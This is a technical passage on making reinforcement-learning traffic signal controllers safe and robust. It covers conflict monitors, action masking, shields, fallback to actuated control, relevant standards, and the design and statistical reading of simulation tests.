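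The monitor takes a fraction of a second to respond to a conflict. An older model, described in EDI's *NSM 3E NEMA TS 1 Enhanced Signal Monitor Operations Manual* (2017), does not respond to conflicts shorter than 0.2 seconds and always responds to those longer than 0.45 seconds. In 0.45 seconds, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 9 metres, and a driver waiting on the side road has hardly reacted to the green.

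The Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual* recommends that the lights flash red on every approach after a malfunction. Drivers then stop and take turns, which slows traffic greatly, but no one relies on a green light. A learned controller that repeatedly tripped the monitor would cause long delays but would never show conflicting greens for more than a fraction of a second.

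The monitor also responds if an approach goes dark, if one signal shows two colours at once, or if a yellow is shorter than a fixed minimum. It does not check the yellow against the length engineers calculated for that road. A 45 mph road needs a 4.3-second yellow, so if the fixed minimum is lower, the monitor will accept a yellow that is too short.

It also cannot detect where a lamp points. Jefferson County, Colorado (2021) tells residents that crashes and strong winds sometimes turn signal heads towards the wrong approach. Drivers on two crossing roads may then both see green, even though every voltage is correct.

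### Masking forbidden choices

Kwesiga and colleagues apply the permitted list inside the neural network's choice, by a method called invalid-action masking. The actor network gives each pair of phases a score z, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

Before each choice, the program works out which pairs the signal can legally serve next. It replaces the scores of the other pairs with large negative numbers, which makes their probabilities almost zero.

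Suppose phases 2 and 6 are green, and phase 2 has completed its minimum green but phase 6 has not. Phase 6 must continue, so the only possible combinations are 2+6 and 1+6.

| Pair | Score | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4+8 | 3 | 57% | 0% |
| 2+6 | 2 | 21% | 73% |
| 1+6 | 1 | 8% | 27% |
| The five other pairs | 0 each | 14% in total | 0% |

The mask removes the network's favourite choice and leaves the balance between the two legal ones unchanged.

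The negative number has to be large. If the program used −10 in this example, the six forbidden pairs would still have a combined probability of about 0.003%. If the controller made one such decision every ten seconds, it would choose a forbidden pair about once every four days. With −1,000,000, the computer rounds the probability to exactly zero.

The same limits determine when the network chooses. The program calculates how long each ring must wait before it can change, and the network chooses again after the shorter wait. If one ring must wait 4 more seconds and the other 7, the network chooses again in 4 seconds, with the second ring's phase still fixed.

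As long as the mask is correct, the network cannot select a forbidden pair in training or on the street. But training never corrects the scores of masked pairs, because those scores don't affect the outcome. If an engineer removed the mask after training, the network in the example would choose 4+8 more than half the time.

The mask depends on which phases are running and for how long. A program in the cabinet can get this information from the signal controller over a wire, so lost vehicle messages do not weaken the mask. A program on a distant server may have an outdated signal state, which is one reason for the signal controller to check every request again.

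### Shields and refused requests

A shield is a filter that checks each choice the network makes and replaces any that breaks a rule. Engineers can add one to a trained network without retraining it.

*Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Müller, Rangras and colleagues, 2021) describes such a filter for a simulated intersection in Lemgo, Germany. Every second, the learned controller requests one of seven phases, and a logic unit either keeps the current phase or starts a transition. For example, the unit ignores a request that would cut short the minimum green for pedestrians. Traffic engineers programmed the unit in commercial software that cities also use for real signals, and included clearance times for every combination of conflicting movements.

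The learned controller trained with this unit in place, so it encountered refused requests during training. Its inputs include the phase it last requested and how long that request has been pending. Müller and colleagues designed the unit to be deployed on the street with the trained network.

A network given a shield only at deployment has no such experience. If it requests the same forbidden phase every second and the shield keeps the current phase each time, the signals stay legal, but the other roads never get a green. Some signal controllers treat this as a serious fault. In RSMP Nordic's *Signal Exchange List*, which defines alarms for Nordic signals, the controller enters failure mode when a request for green stays blocked for too long. A shield therefore needs a rule for what to do after a refusal, such as moving to the next phase in a fixed order once the current green reaches its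 maximum.

### Penalties and the SafeLight experiment

Designers can also let the controller choose any action and penalize unsafe ones during training. *SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2022), an early study, compared penalties with a filter. Its rules concerned permitted left turns, in which drivers turn through gaps in oncoming traffic without a green arrow. One rule treats such a turn as unsafe if more than 15% of oncoming vehicles exceed 45 mph.

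In one version of SafeLight, a filter turns the left-turn signal red whenever the rules classify the turn as unsafe. A second version lowers the reward according to the difference between the network's preferences and the safe choice. The third adds the same difference to the loss, the error that training tries to reduce.

Du and colleagues made simulated drivers more likely to ignore vehicles already in the intersection, so that there would be enough collisions to count. Readers can therefore use the counts to rank the controllers but not to forecast crashes. The table gives averages over ten runs at an artificial intersection.

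| Controller | Average delay (s) | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 27.4 | 7.0 |
| Learned, no safety rules | 10.7 | 24.5 |
| Learned, safety term in the loss | 13.1 | 3.8 |
| Learned, filter | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| Learned, penalty in the reward | 16.6 | 0.0 |

The controller without safety rules had the shortest delay and 3.5 times as many collisions as the fixed plan.

The filter and the reward penalty each removed at least 99% of these collisions and added about six seconds of delay. The difference between them is too small to matter. The filter had two collisions in ten runs, and a controller with the same collision rate would have none in ten runs about 14% of the time.

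With a different learning method, the filter removed 94% of collisions at the artificial intersection and 86% at one modelled on Cologne. An older penalty, a weighted sum of delay and safety, worked when the phases kept a fixed order but failed when the controller could choose any phase. Du and colleagues attribute the failure to weights that need adjusting for each setting. In Yang and colleagues' test of speed controllers, fixed constraints also prevented collisions that a penalty alone did not.

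A penalty makes unsafe choices rarer in situations like those in training, but it doesn't guarantee that any single decision is safe. A filter guarantees that every choice follows its rules, though the rules may be incomplete. Du and colleagues replayed the collisions that still occurred with the filter and found that all of them involved a yellow light. In one case, a car turned left on green as an oncoming car entered on yellow. In another, a car that had entered on yellow was still in the intersection when conflicting traffic started. An adequate red clearance would prevent the second kind of collision.

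SafeLight's filter also needs data on oncoming traffic, and Du and colleagues assumed accurate detection. Suppose three fast cars are approaching and only 20% of vehicles report by radio. There is a 51% chance that none of the three reports, in which case the filter would not stop the turn. A filter that relies on radio should treat missing data as oncoming traffic. Giving every left turn its own arrow, as Kwesiga and colleagues do, avoids the problem and adds only some delay.

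### When to hand over to a simpler controller

A signal that obeys all these rules can still serve the wrong road if its traffic data are poor. A simpler controller then needs to take over. Actuated control suits an intersection with working detectors, because it needs no radio. If the detectors have also failed, the signal can run a fixed plan, which needs no traffic data. According to FHWA, modern US controllers do not explicitly support fixed-time operation, but engineers can produce it by placing a permanent call on every phase and setting the maximum green to the planned length.

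Poor radio data do not justify switching the signals to flashing. The Nordic alarm list classes a lost connection to the central control system as a minor fault. EDI's monitor does switch the signals to flashing if it stops receiving messages from the signal controller, but the two devices use that link to check each other.

The fallback program can monitor the age of the newest vehicle report and the share of vehicles reporting on each approach. It should use the report's age only while a detector registers traffic, because an empty road at night would otherwise look like a broken link. It can estimate the reporting share by dividing the number of reporting vehicles by the detector's count.

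The estimated share of vehicles that report is noisy. Suppose an approach carries 300 vehicles an hour, 25% of them report, and the fallback starts when the estimate falls below 20%. In five minutes, about 25 vehicles pass, and the estimate falls below 20% by chance about one time in five. Over 30 minutes, that chance drops to about 6%. A long window is acceptable here because the age of the reports reveals a sudden failure much faster.

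The right thresholds depend on the site and on the conditions in which the learned controller has performed well. For a controller that works with at least 20% of vehicles reporting, engineers might start with these rules:

- Hand over to actuated control if the newest report on any approach with traffic stays more than 2 seconds old for 10 seconds, or if the share on any approach falls below 20% over 30 minutes.
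- Return to the learned controller after 10 minutes without a break in which reports are less than a second old and every approach has a share above 30%.

Suppose 45% of vehicles report on every approach, and a truck parks beside the roadside unit.

| Time | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00:00 | The truck blocks all reports from the south | The learned controller continues |
| 8:00:02 | The newest report is 2 seconds old | The 10-second count starts |
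| 8:00:12 | Reports are still missing | Actuated control takes over, and the current green continues |
| 8:07:00 | The truck leaves | The 10-minute count starts |
| 8:09:00 | Another truck blocks the reports for 5 seconds | The 10-minute count starts again at 8:09:05 |
| 8:19:05 | Ten minutes of good data are complete | The learned controller resumes at the next phase change |

For the first 12 seconds, the learned controller uses outdated data. The minimum green and clearance times still apply, so the likely result is one badly timed green.

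Waiting to return control to the learned controller does less harm than switching back and forth. If the link alternates between 30 good seconds and 30 bad ones, and control changes hands every time, there are 120 hand-overs an hour. If each causes one extra phase change, with 5.7 seconds of yellow and red clearance, the intersection loses more than 11 minutes of green an hour. Drivers also face 120 extra yellows an hour, each with some risk of hard braking. Under the ten-minute rule, the same link causes one hand-over, and actuated control stays in charge until the link recovers.

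After the first two losses of contact with the signal controller in a day, EDI's monitor resumes normal operation when messages return, but after the third, someone has to reset it. A fallback program could likewise stay with actuated control after a third hand-over in a day until an engineer has checked the link.

A hand-over can also make speed advice wrong, because approaching cars may have set their speed for a green that the learned controller announced. The fallback should keep any change time already announced, even if this wastes a few seconds of green. After that, it can broadcast only the earliest and latest times of each change until its own forecasts are ready.

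The learned program may stop. Under the requirements that the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE) lists for NTCIP 1202, a signal controller can report when an outside program last sent it data, and an operator can disable the exchange. A backup timer restarts whenever one of a chosen set of commands arrives and runs out if those commands stop.

### A short safety argument

A safety argument is the set of claims that must be true for a system to be acceptably safe, with evidence for each. Fixed rules can support only a short part of this argument for a learned signal controller.

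| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Whatever messages arrive, conflicting greens last no longer than the monitor's reaction time | Inspection of the monitor's card and the direction of the lamps, and a test of the monitor |
| Every green reaches its minimum, and every change includes the full yellow and red clearance | Locked settings in the signal controller, and a test that sends it illegal requests |
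| If vehicle reports stop, actuated control takes over within 12 seconds | Tests that block, delay and thin out the reports |

The first claim is the strongest because the monitor measures voltages and uses no vehicle data, but the evidence for it must still apply to the particular intersection. In the Washington State transport department's bench test (WSDOT, 2024), technicians replace the monitor's card with a laboratory card, then put the original back. A pass therefore shows that the monitor works, but not that the jumpers on the original card are set correctly. EDI recommends testing the monitor at least once a year.

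The second claim holds only if the learned program has no permission to change the signal's settings. The ITE requirements let a remote computer set a phase's minimum green from 0 to 255 seconds and its yellow from 0 to 25.5 seconds. A program with full access could therefore remove the limits meant to restrain it. The monitor would catch a very short yellow, but its listed checks do not include a minimum green.

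After a fault, engineers can compare the monitor's records with the learned controller's requests to help find the cause. EDI's monitor stores lamp states at 0.05-second intervals for up to 30 seconds before each of the last five faults.

Rear-end conflicts need separate tests, because a controller can obey every rule and still change phase too often. With a 5-second minimum green and 5.7 seconds of clearance, a signal could legally change about 336 times an hour, compared with 80 for a two-phase signal with a 90-second cycle. Engineers can limit the number of changes, but they have to measure hard braking and low time-to-collision (TTC) events to find a safe limit.

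A controller that issues only legal commands can also leave an approach without a green. FHWA's manual describes a setting, minimum recall, that places a call on a phase in every cycle whether or not a vehicle is there. This helps drivers whom neither radio nor detectors have picked up. But an outside program can hold one phase or omit another, so engineers need to test whether those commands can override the recall. The test should record the longest wait on each approach while all reports from that approach are missing.

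The conflict monitor cannot detect bad speed advice, because it measures lamps and not radio messages. *Conflict monitor status*, an entry in the Florida Department of Transportation's plan for connected road systems, describes a similar check for the radio link, in which the roadside equipment enters a failsafe mode if the signal information sent to vehicles differs from what the lamps show. This check can catch a message that reports green while the lamp is red, but it cannot catch a wrong forecast in time. For example, a forecast that green will end in eight seconds can be checked against the lamp only eight seconds later. Tests therefore have to include late and wrong forecasts, with the car's own braking as the last protection.

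### Which standards apply

NEMA's *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements* (2016), known as TS 2, covers the signal controller, conflict monitor, lamp switches, detectors and wiring in the cabinet. It includes tests for heat, vibration and power cuts. Its contents list has sections on fixed-time and actuated control but none on learned control or vehicle radios. The current edition is from 2021.

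The other three standards apply mainly to vehicles. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that misses a red lamp in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including errors from training data. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product, such as a driverless car, has to address. A manufacturer could list a signal's messages in that case as something the car depends on, but the standard does not provide a way to approve the signal.

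NTCIP 1202 connects the two sides most directly. It standardizes commands to the signal controller, and according to ITE's *NTCIP 1202 v04 Actuated Signal Control*, version 4 may also define how the controller sends signal timing to a roadside unit. ITE reports that the responsible committee approved that version as a recommended standard in July 2025. Because NTCIP 1202 is a standard for data exchange, a correctly formatted message can still contain a bad forecast.

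None of these standards covers a signal and the vehicles it advises as one system. Suppose a signal's forecasts reach cars one second late, but a car's speed planner allows for a delay of only half a second. At 15 metres per second, the car needs 7.5 metres more to stop than its planner expects, even if the cabinet equipment meets TS 2 and the car's developers followed ISO 21448 using the half-second assumption. The road agency and the vehicle maker therefore have to agree on a maximum delay, and each has to show that its part of the link stays within it.

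## How to design a robustness test and read its results

A road agency and a vehicle maker that agree on a maximum message delay need to know how well the controller performs at that delay, with and without message loss. A simulator can test both cases, but only under the conditions someone chose to simulate.

### Writing the plan before the first run

Suppose a city wants to test a learned signal controller that relies on vehicle reports. The engineers list the conditions that could vary on the street and choose settings for each.

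| Condition | Settings |
|---|---|
| Reporting share | 5, 10, 20, 40, 70 and 100% |
| Added latency | 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds |
| Added message loss | 0, 10, 20, 30 and 50% |
| Channel capacity | 1, 3 and 20 megabits per second |

These settings make 6 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 450 combinations. The engineers run each one 20 times, using a different random seed each time to vary the simulated arrivals and driver behaviour. If each of the 9,000 runs covers an hour, the test simulates 375 days of traffic.

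The ranges should start from field measurements and extend beyond them, because a controller may cope well up to a point and then fail quickly. In *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023) removed the speed and position of randomly chosen vehicles in a simulation of Manhattan. Under one learned controller, delay rose by only 3% when the probability of missing data went from 20% to 40%, but by another 40% when it went from 40% to 60%, an increase that a test stopping at a missing-data probability of 40% would have missed.

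The engineers also need to set the pass criteria in advance, or they may be tempted to pick whichever measure looks best afterwards. For this controller, they might require that in every combination:

- average delay is at most 5% higher than under actuated control
- conflicts per 1,000 vehicles are at most 5% higher than under actuated control
- no driver waits more than three minutes.

Delay and conflicts have separate limits, so less delay cannot make up for too many conflicts. Requiring the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below the limit is better than requiring "no significant difference", because a test with very few runs will rarely find a significant difference. Suppose the estimate is 2% more delay and the interval runs from −4% to +8%. If the limit is below 8%, the controller has not yet passed, and the engineers need more runs.

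### Faults that interact

The cheapest test varies one condition at a time and keeps the others at their best settings. It needs only 16 combinations, or 320 runs, but it cannot detect an interaction, in which the effect of one fault depends on another:

interaction = both faults − first fault only − second fault only + no faults

Suppose average delay is 30 seconds without faults, 33 when few vehicles report, 32 when latency is high, and 45 with both. Adding the increases from the separate tests gives 35 seconds for the combination, so the interaction adds another 10.

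Latency and loss can interact because both make data older. If latency is 0.6 seconds and a burst of losses lasts 0.6 seconds, a car's newest data are 1.2 seconds old when the next message arrives. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 3 metres per second squared after a 1.2-second delay needs 55.5 metres to stop. The 3.5-second yellow for that speed allows for 52.5 metres, which would have been enough if only one of the faults had occurred.

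Reporting share and channel capacity also interact. If all 200 vehicles have radios, they load the channel with 4.8 megabits per second, but at a 20% share they produce only about 1. Reducing capacity from 20 to 3 megabits per second would therefore have little effect at the 20% share but would overload the channel if every vehicle reported. Overload causes further message loss and delay, so the engineers should record the resulting loss and latency as well as the settings they chose.

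### Covering more combinations with fewer runs

A fractional design tests a chosen subset of the combinations of settings. The four conditions, each with one good and one poor setting, give 16 combinations. The engineers can run the eight with an even number of poor settings: none, each of the six pairs, and all four. At 20 seeds each, that takes 160 runs.

Each condition is poor in four of the eight combinations, so comparing those four with the other four gives an estimate of its effect. However, the design mixes some interactions together. For example, it cannot separate the interaction between reporting share and latency from the one between loss and capacity. If their combined effect is large, running the other eight combinations will separate them.

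Testing only two settings per condition also leaves out the settings in between. Another design keeps all the original settings and pairs every setting of one condition with every setting of each other condition at least once. Thirty combinations, or 600 runs, are enough. This design will include any pair of settings that causes a failure, but it may miss a failure that needs three settings together.

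The engineers can then search for the worst case. They start from the worst of the 30 combinations, change one condition to a neighbouring setting, keep the change if the result gets worse, and repeat. They should limit the search to combinations that could occur at the site. They should also rerun the worst case with new seeds, because the worst result tends to be partly bad luck. If all 450 combinations were equally good and each average had a standard error of 2 seconds, the worst would still look about 6 seconds worse than the typical one. The search does not show how often the failures it finds would occur on the street.

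The worst case may lie in the middle of a range. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* tested CAV shares from 0 to 100% and got the lowest reward at 40%, 37% worse than at the best share. But the reward at 40% was −472 ± 366. If ±366 is the standard deviation of single runs, and the spread is similar at the best share, each share would need about 66 runs for the difference to be twice its standard error. Safety violations rose again at 100%, which the paper suggests may come from too much coordination between CAVs.

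### How many seeds

Running each seed both with and without faults gives a more precise estimate of the faults' effect from the same number of seeds. Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SIGN-MAPPO*, did this when they tested a learned controller for CAVs at an intersection without signals. They added message delays of 30 to 180 milliseconds and message losses of 10 to 50%, and compared each run with a fault-free run on the same seed. The same vehicles arrive at the same times in both runs, so a busy hour raises vehicle delay in both and its effect largely cancels out in the comparison.

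If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, and the two runs in a pair have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is

σ_difference = σ√(2(1 − ρ))

With σ at 4 seconds, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is 5.7 seconds if the runs are unrelated and 2.5 seconds if they are paired with a correlation of 0.8. The paired test therefore needs only a fifth as many runs for the same precision. Radio faults need their own stream of random numbers, because otherwise adding a lost message could change which vehicles arrive afterwards.

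Varying only the traffic seed misses differences that arise in training. Two controllers with the same design and training data can behave differently because training is random. Suppose results vary with a standard deviation of 3 seconds between trained copies and 4 seconds between traffic runs of the same copy. Twenty runs of one copy estimate that copy's average with a standard error of 0.9 seconds. Four runs of each of five copies, also twenty in total, estimate the design's average with a standard error of 1.6 seconds. A city that will install one particular copy needs repeated runs of that copy, while a researcher who recommends a method needs runs of several copies.

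A large test plan also produces false alarms. If the engineers test each of 450 combinations at the 5% level, about 22 will appear to show a difference where none exists. The engineers can check for these by using new random seeds to rerun every combination that showed a difference.

### What to compare the controller with

A controller's measured improvement can vary widely with the baseline. In *HALO*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2026) simulated a Manhattan-like network of 2,668 intersections as traffic built up to its peak. Average travel time under their learned controller was 53% lower than under a fixed plan, 41% lower than under max pressure and 6% lower than under the best competing learned controller. They did not compare it with actuated control.

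Labels can hide differences between baselines as well. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* reports 46% less delay than fixed-time control and 34% less than actuated control. Its actuated controller sets the length of each green from the queue:

green = 15 + 45 × min(queue / 50, 1)

With 10 cars waiting, the green lasts 24 seconds. Ordinary actuated control ends a green when a gap appears in the traffic, so the green could be shorter if the queue cleared early. The 34% figure therefore applies to this rule, and a typical street controller might do better or worse.

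Kwesiga and colleagues set a harder test by comparing their learned controller with actuated control that had detectors for every movement, the same minimum greens and clearance times, and timings optimized in Synchro, a commercial signal-timing program. They reoptimized these timings for each new traffic pattern but left the learned controller unchanged. The learned controller reduced delay by 11 to 32%. Each comparison used ten two-hour runs and excluded the first 15 minutes of each run, when the simulated roads were still filling up.

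Each test pattern also had a score for how unfamiliar it was, from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for completely different ones. The controller trained only on pattern A beat actuated control on most movements when the score was 0.22. It lost to actuated control in the eastbound movements on pattern D, which scored 0.60.

The controller trained on three patterns, A, B and C, mostly avoided this weakness, but its test was easier because D differs from B by only 0.35. Its performance on a pattern that differs by 0.60 from everything in its training is unknown. The extra variety did not make it noticeably worse on pattern A, although training took about 1,250 episodes to settle instead of 500.

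Kwesiga and colleagues chose traffic volumes between 50 and 105% of the intersection's capacity. The controllers behave alike at lower volumes, where minimum green times largely determine the timing, and well above capacity, where most greens reach their maximum. The gains therefore apply to busy periods, and the average gain over a whole day would probably be smaller.

The best baseline can change with traffic. In Shi and colleagues' simulations, a simple rule that responded to moving and stopped cars cut travel time by 43% compared with a fixed plan in normal traffic, but increased it by 9% when traffic doubled. A test across several conditions therefore needs more than one baseline, and each should have only the data it would have on the street. Actuated control that uses road detectors doesn't depend on radio messages, so its delay stays level as radio faults get worse. The fault level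 at which the learned controller starts to cause more delay than actuated control is a sensible point to switch to actuated control.

### Blocked lanes

Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, tested four learned controllers in SUMO with two random incidents per simulated hour. Each incident blocked one or more lanes. Drivers slowed to about 8 km/h near it, changed lanes early, and sometimes took another route if they had heard about it or noticed unusual delay.

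The table shows average travel time in seconds on three of the five networks: a grid with 16 intersections, a road in Cologne with three intersections, and part of Ingolstadt with 21 intersections. "Greedy" is a written rule that gives green to the phase with the most approaching vehicles.

| Controller | Grid, normal | Grid, incidents | Cologne road, normal | Cologne road, incidents | Ingolstadt, normal | Ingolstadt, incidents |
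|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 205 | 214 | 76 | 117 | 295 | 309 |
| Greedy | 145 | 161 | 135 | 158 | 302 | 334 |
| IDQN (learned) | 146 | 192 | 92 | 150 | 243 | 263 |
| MPLight (learned) | 160 | 187 | 111 | 179 | 285 | 307 |
| IPPO (learned) | 224 | 271 | 115 | 190 | 310 | 337 |
| FMA2C (learned) | 216 | 234 | 88 | 127 | 253 | 282 |

On the grid, every learned controller was slower than the greedy rule during incidents. On the Cologne road, the fixed plan beat all of them even without incidents. In Ingolstadt, IDQN was the fastest with and without incidents. IDQN trains each signal separately, while FMA2C has regional controllers that set goals for the signals below them.

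The learned controllers' figures overstate their typical performance because they come from the best stretch of training, which was 10 consecutive episodes for IDQN and MPLight and 100 for the other two. That performance did not always last, and on the grid with incidents, IPPO's travel time at the end of training was nearly six times its best.

Training with incidents did not reliably help, and controllers trained in normal traffic often did better during incidents. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the incident-trained controllers overfitted to the particular incidents in training. None of the four controllers had an explicit way to recognize an incident. Kwesiga and colleagues' training with varied demand may have worked better because a change in demand shows up directly in the vehicle counts.

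Nguyen and colleagues also measure robustness by the percentage increase in travel time, which can favour a controller that was already slow without incidents. On the grid, incidents raised travel time by 9% under FMA2C and 32% under IDQN, but trips under IDQN were still 42 seconds shorter. Reports that use this percentage should therefore also give the actual travel times. The experiments did not measure safety.

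### Measuring near-collisions

For one car following another, TTC is

TTC = gap / (speed of the car behind − speed of the car ahead)

Time to collision (TTC) is defined only when the car behind is faster. If one car follows another two metres behind, both at 20 metres per second, there is no TTC, though the driver behind could hardly avoid a collision if the car ahead braked hard.

Post-encroachment time suits crossing paths better than time to collision (TTC). It is the time between one vehicle leaving the area where two paths cross and the next vehicle entering it. If a left-turning car clears that area at 8:00:04.0 and an oncoming car reaches it at 8:00:05.2, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. This measure uses the vehicles' actual movements, while TTC assumes they keep their present speed and path. Neither measures how severe a collision would have been.

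A count of near-collisions depends on the threshold (the TTC or post-encroachment time below which an event counts) and on exposure, the amount of traffic that could have been involved. Suppose one controller has 100 conflicts while 1,000 vehicles cross and another has 90 while 750 cross. The second has the lower count but the higher rate, 12 per 100 vehicles instead of 10. A faulty controller can seem safe because few cars get through. Fan and colleagues report that 97.5% of crossings were completed, as well as a collision rate of 0.10%, which makes it easier to check whether the collision rate is low only because few cars got through.

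The simulated drivers matter at least as much. SUMO's Krauss model, which many of these studies use, limits each car to a safe speed:

v_safe = v_ahead + (gap − v_ahead × t) / ((v_ahead + v) / (2b) + t)

Here v is the car's own speed, t its reaction time and b its maximum braking rate. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, 40 metres behind one travelling at 10. If the following car has a reaction time of 1 second and a maximum braking rate of 4.5 metres per second squared, its safe speed is 16.9 metres per second. In the model it slows down at once, but a real driver looking at a phone might not.

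Krauss designed his car-following model to avoid collisions, so a run without rear-end crashes may reflect the model rather than the controller. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* also assumes that every driver obeys the signal, so no fault in the controller could make a simulated driver run a red light.

Engineers can check whether a simulation can detect danger by adding a known hazard. For example, they could shorten the yellow light on a 45 mph road from 4.3 seconds to 1 second. If hard braking, red-light entries and conflicts hardly change, the simulation is not suitable for judging the safety of a learned controller. The engineers would then need to simulate drivers with varied reaction times, including some who follow too closely or enter the intersection late.

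### One study of conflicts and automated cars

Karbasi, Yang and Razavi (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Traffic Signal Control and Connected and Automated Vehicles*, counted conflicts at one simulated intersection as the proportion of CAVs rose. In each test, 1,200 vehicles crossed in 90 minutes, with the signal controlled by either SUMO's default fixed plan or a learned controller trained to reduce waiting. The CAVs followed programmed driving rules and exchanged data only with each other, so their proportion does not measure how many vehicles report to the signal or how many are under learned control.

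| Proportion of CAVs | Rear-end conflicts, fixed plan | Rear-end conflicts, learned signal | Crossing conflicts, fixed plan | Crossing conflicts, learned signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,582 | 592 | 253 | 225 |
| 20% | 2,109 | 477 | 178 | 152 |
| 40% | 1,629 | 380 | 137 | 113 |
| 100% | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When all drivers were human, the learned signal had 77% fewer rear-end conflicts than the fixed plan, probably because fewer cars had to stop. The fixed plan was not tuned to the traffic, so a better plan might have achieved part of this reduction. Crossing conflicts fell by 11%. That drop of 28 conflicts is only 1.3 standard deviations if conflicts are independent, so it could be due to chance, and Karbasi and colleagues report no repeat runs.

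The fall in conflicts as CAVs replace human drivers is harder to interpret, because the definition of a conflict is different for CAVs. A human-driven car has a conflict when its TTC is 1.5 seconds or less, but a CAV has one only when its TTC is 0.5 seconds or less. Karbasi and colleagues follow earlier research in using the lower threshold, which reflects a computer's faster reactions. But with that threshold, replacing a driver with a computer would reduce the count even if the car moved exactly the same way.

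If TTC values in conflicts were spread evenly between 0 and 1.5 seconds, the lower threshold would remove two-thirds of the conflicts of every car that became a CAV. At a 40% CAV share, total conflicts under the fixed plan would then fall by 27% without any change in driving. The measured fall was 38%, so by this rough calculation the threshold could account for about 70% of it. The real distribution may be different, and counting conflicts for all vehicles at both thresholds would show how much of the fall came from the threshold.

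The totals also suggest that the 1.5-second threshold counts a lot of ordinary driving as conflicts. With the fixed plan and no CAVs, there were 2,835 conflicts among 1,200 vehicles, or more than two per vehicle.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) reports up to 86% fewer conflicts than its baselines on a network of 18 intersections, across different shares of automated vehicles. Its controller takes a computed conflict risk as an input, and its reward includes safety. A second safety measure, not used in training, would help show whether the roads became safer or the controller just learned to score well on the training measure.

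### When nothing goes wrong

A test may end without a single collision. If the true chance of a collision in each run is p, the chance of none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence, which is close to

highest rate = 3 / n

If a controller has no collisions in 300 runs, its true collision rate could still be as high as about 1%, according to the rule of three for 95% confidence. A single collision would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

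If each run covers one hour, a collision in 1% of runs is equivalent to one every 100 hours, or about 88 a year at an intersection that is always busy. To rule out more than one a year, the engineers would need about 26,000 simulated hours without a collision, and the result would still depend on how realistic the simulated drivers were.

A claim about the collision rate also needs enough independent runs in the conditions it covers. If the city's 30 combinations each have 20 runs without a collision, the 600 runs together are consistent with a collision rate of up to 0.5%, but only for that mix of conditions. For any one combination, 20 clean runs are consistent with a rate of up to about 14%. Cutting one long run into 300 pieces does not produce 300 independent runs, because a traffic jam in one piece carries over into the next.

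Comparing two low rates takes even more data. To detect a doubling of a collision rate like Fan and colleagues' 0.10%, a test would need about 12,000 vehicles in each condition. Near-collisions are more common, so measuring them takes fewer runs, but they can stand in for collisions only if the two rates rise and fall together.

### What the main studies tested

The table lists the conditions that each study varied in its tests. A dash means that the tests did not vary the condition.

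| Study | Reporting share | Controlled share | Latency | Loss | Bandwidth | Combined faults | Safety measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues (CoTV) | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | Conflicts |
| Zhang and colleagues (HONEST-CAV) | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | No |
| Mo and colleagues (CVLight) | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | No |
| Zhu and Tan (Com-MP) | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | No |
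| Shi and colleagues | As missing vehicle data | – | – | – | – | – | No |
| Al Rafi and colleagues (Sim2Signal delay tests) | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | No |
| Hu and colleagues (HALight) | As missing lanes | – | Yes | Yes | As fewer messages | Each fault with missing lanes | No |
| Fan and Chung (highway merging) | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | Collisions |
| Fan and colleagues (SIGN-MAPPO fault tests) | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | Faults in two kinds of message | Collisions |
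| Yang and colleagues (speed advice) | – | Yes | – | – | – | Early red with sudden braking | Collisions, red-light violations, TTC |
| Karbasi and colleagues | – | CAVs with written rules | – | – | – | – | Conflicts |
| *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | Conflicts |
| *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* | – | CAV share | – | – | – | – | Violations |
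| Kwesiga and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | – | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | – | No |

The last two studies varied traffic demand and incidents instead of communication. Guo and colleagues varied the proportion of CAVs but published no conflict counts for the lower proportions.

Among these studies, those that made vehicle reports or messages fail at traffic signals measured only how well traffic flowed. Two studies counted collisions while messages were lost, but one simulated a highway ramp and the other an intersection without signals. None of these studies counted conflicts at a signal while varying the share of vehicles reporting, message latency and message loss together, so the city in the example would have to run that test itself.

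## From simulated links to working intersections

A controller that passes a simulated test at 20% message loss may still fail at an intersection with 60% loss, so engineers need measurements from the site. They can then test the controller in increasingly realistic conditions: a simulator that also models the radio channel, a second traffic simulator, a real signal controller, and finally live traffic.

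### Measuring a real radio link

The basic measure of a link is

delivery ratio = messages received / messages sent

A roadside unit can detect missing messages because each Basic Safety Message carries a counter that runs from 0 to 127 and then restarts. If numbers 17, 18 and 21 arrive from one car but 19 and 20 do not, the unit has received three of five messages, or 60%. At ten messages a second, the counter repeats every 12.8 seconds, so the software also needs timestamps to measure longer gaps.

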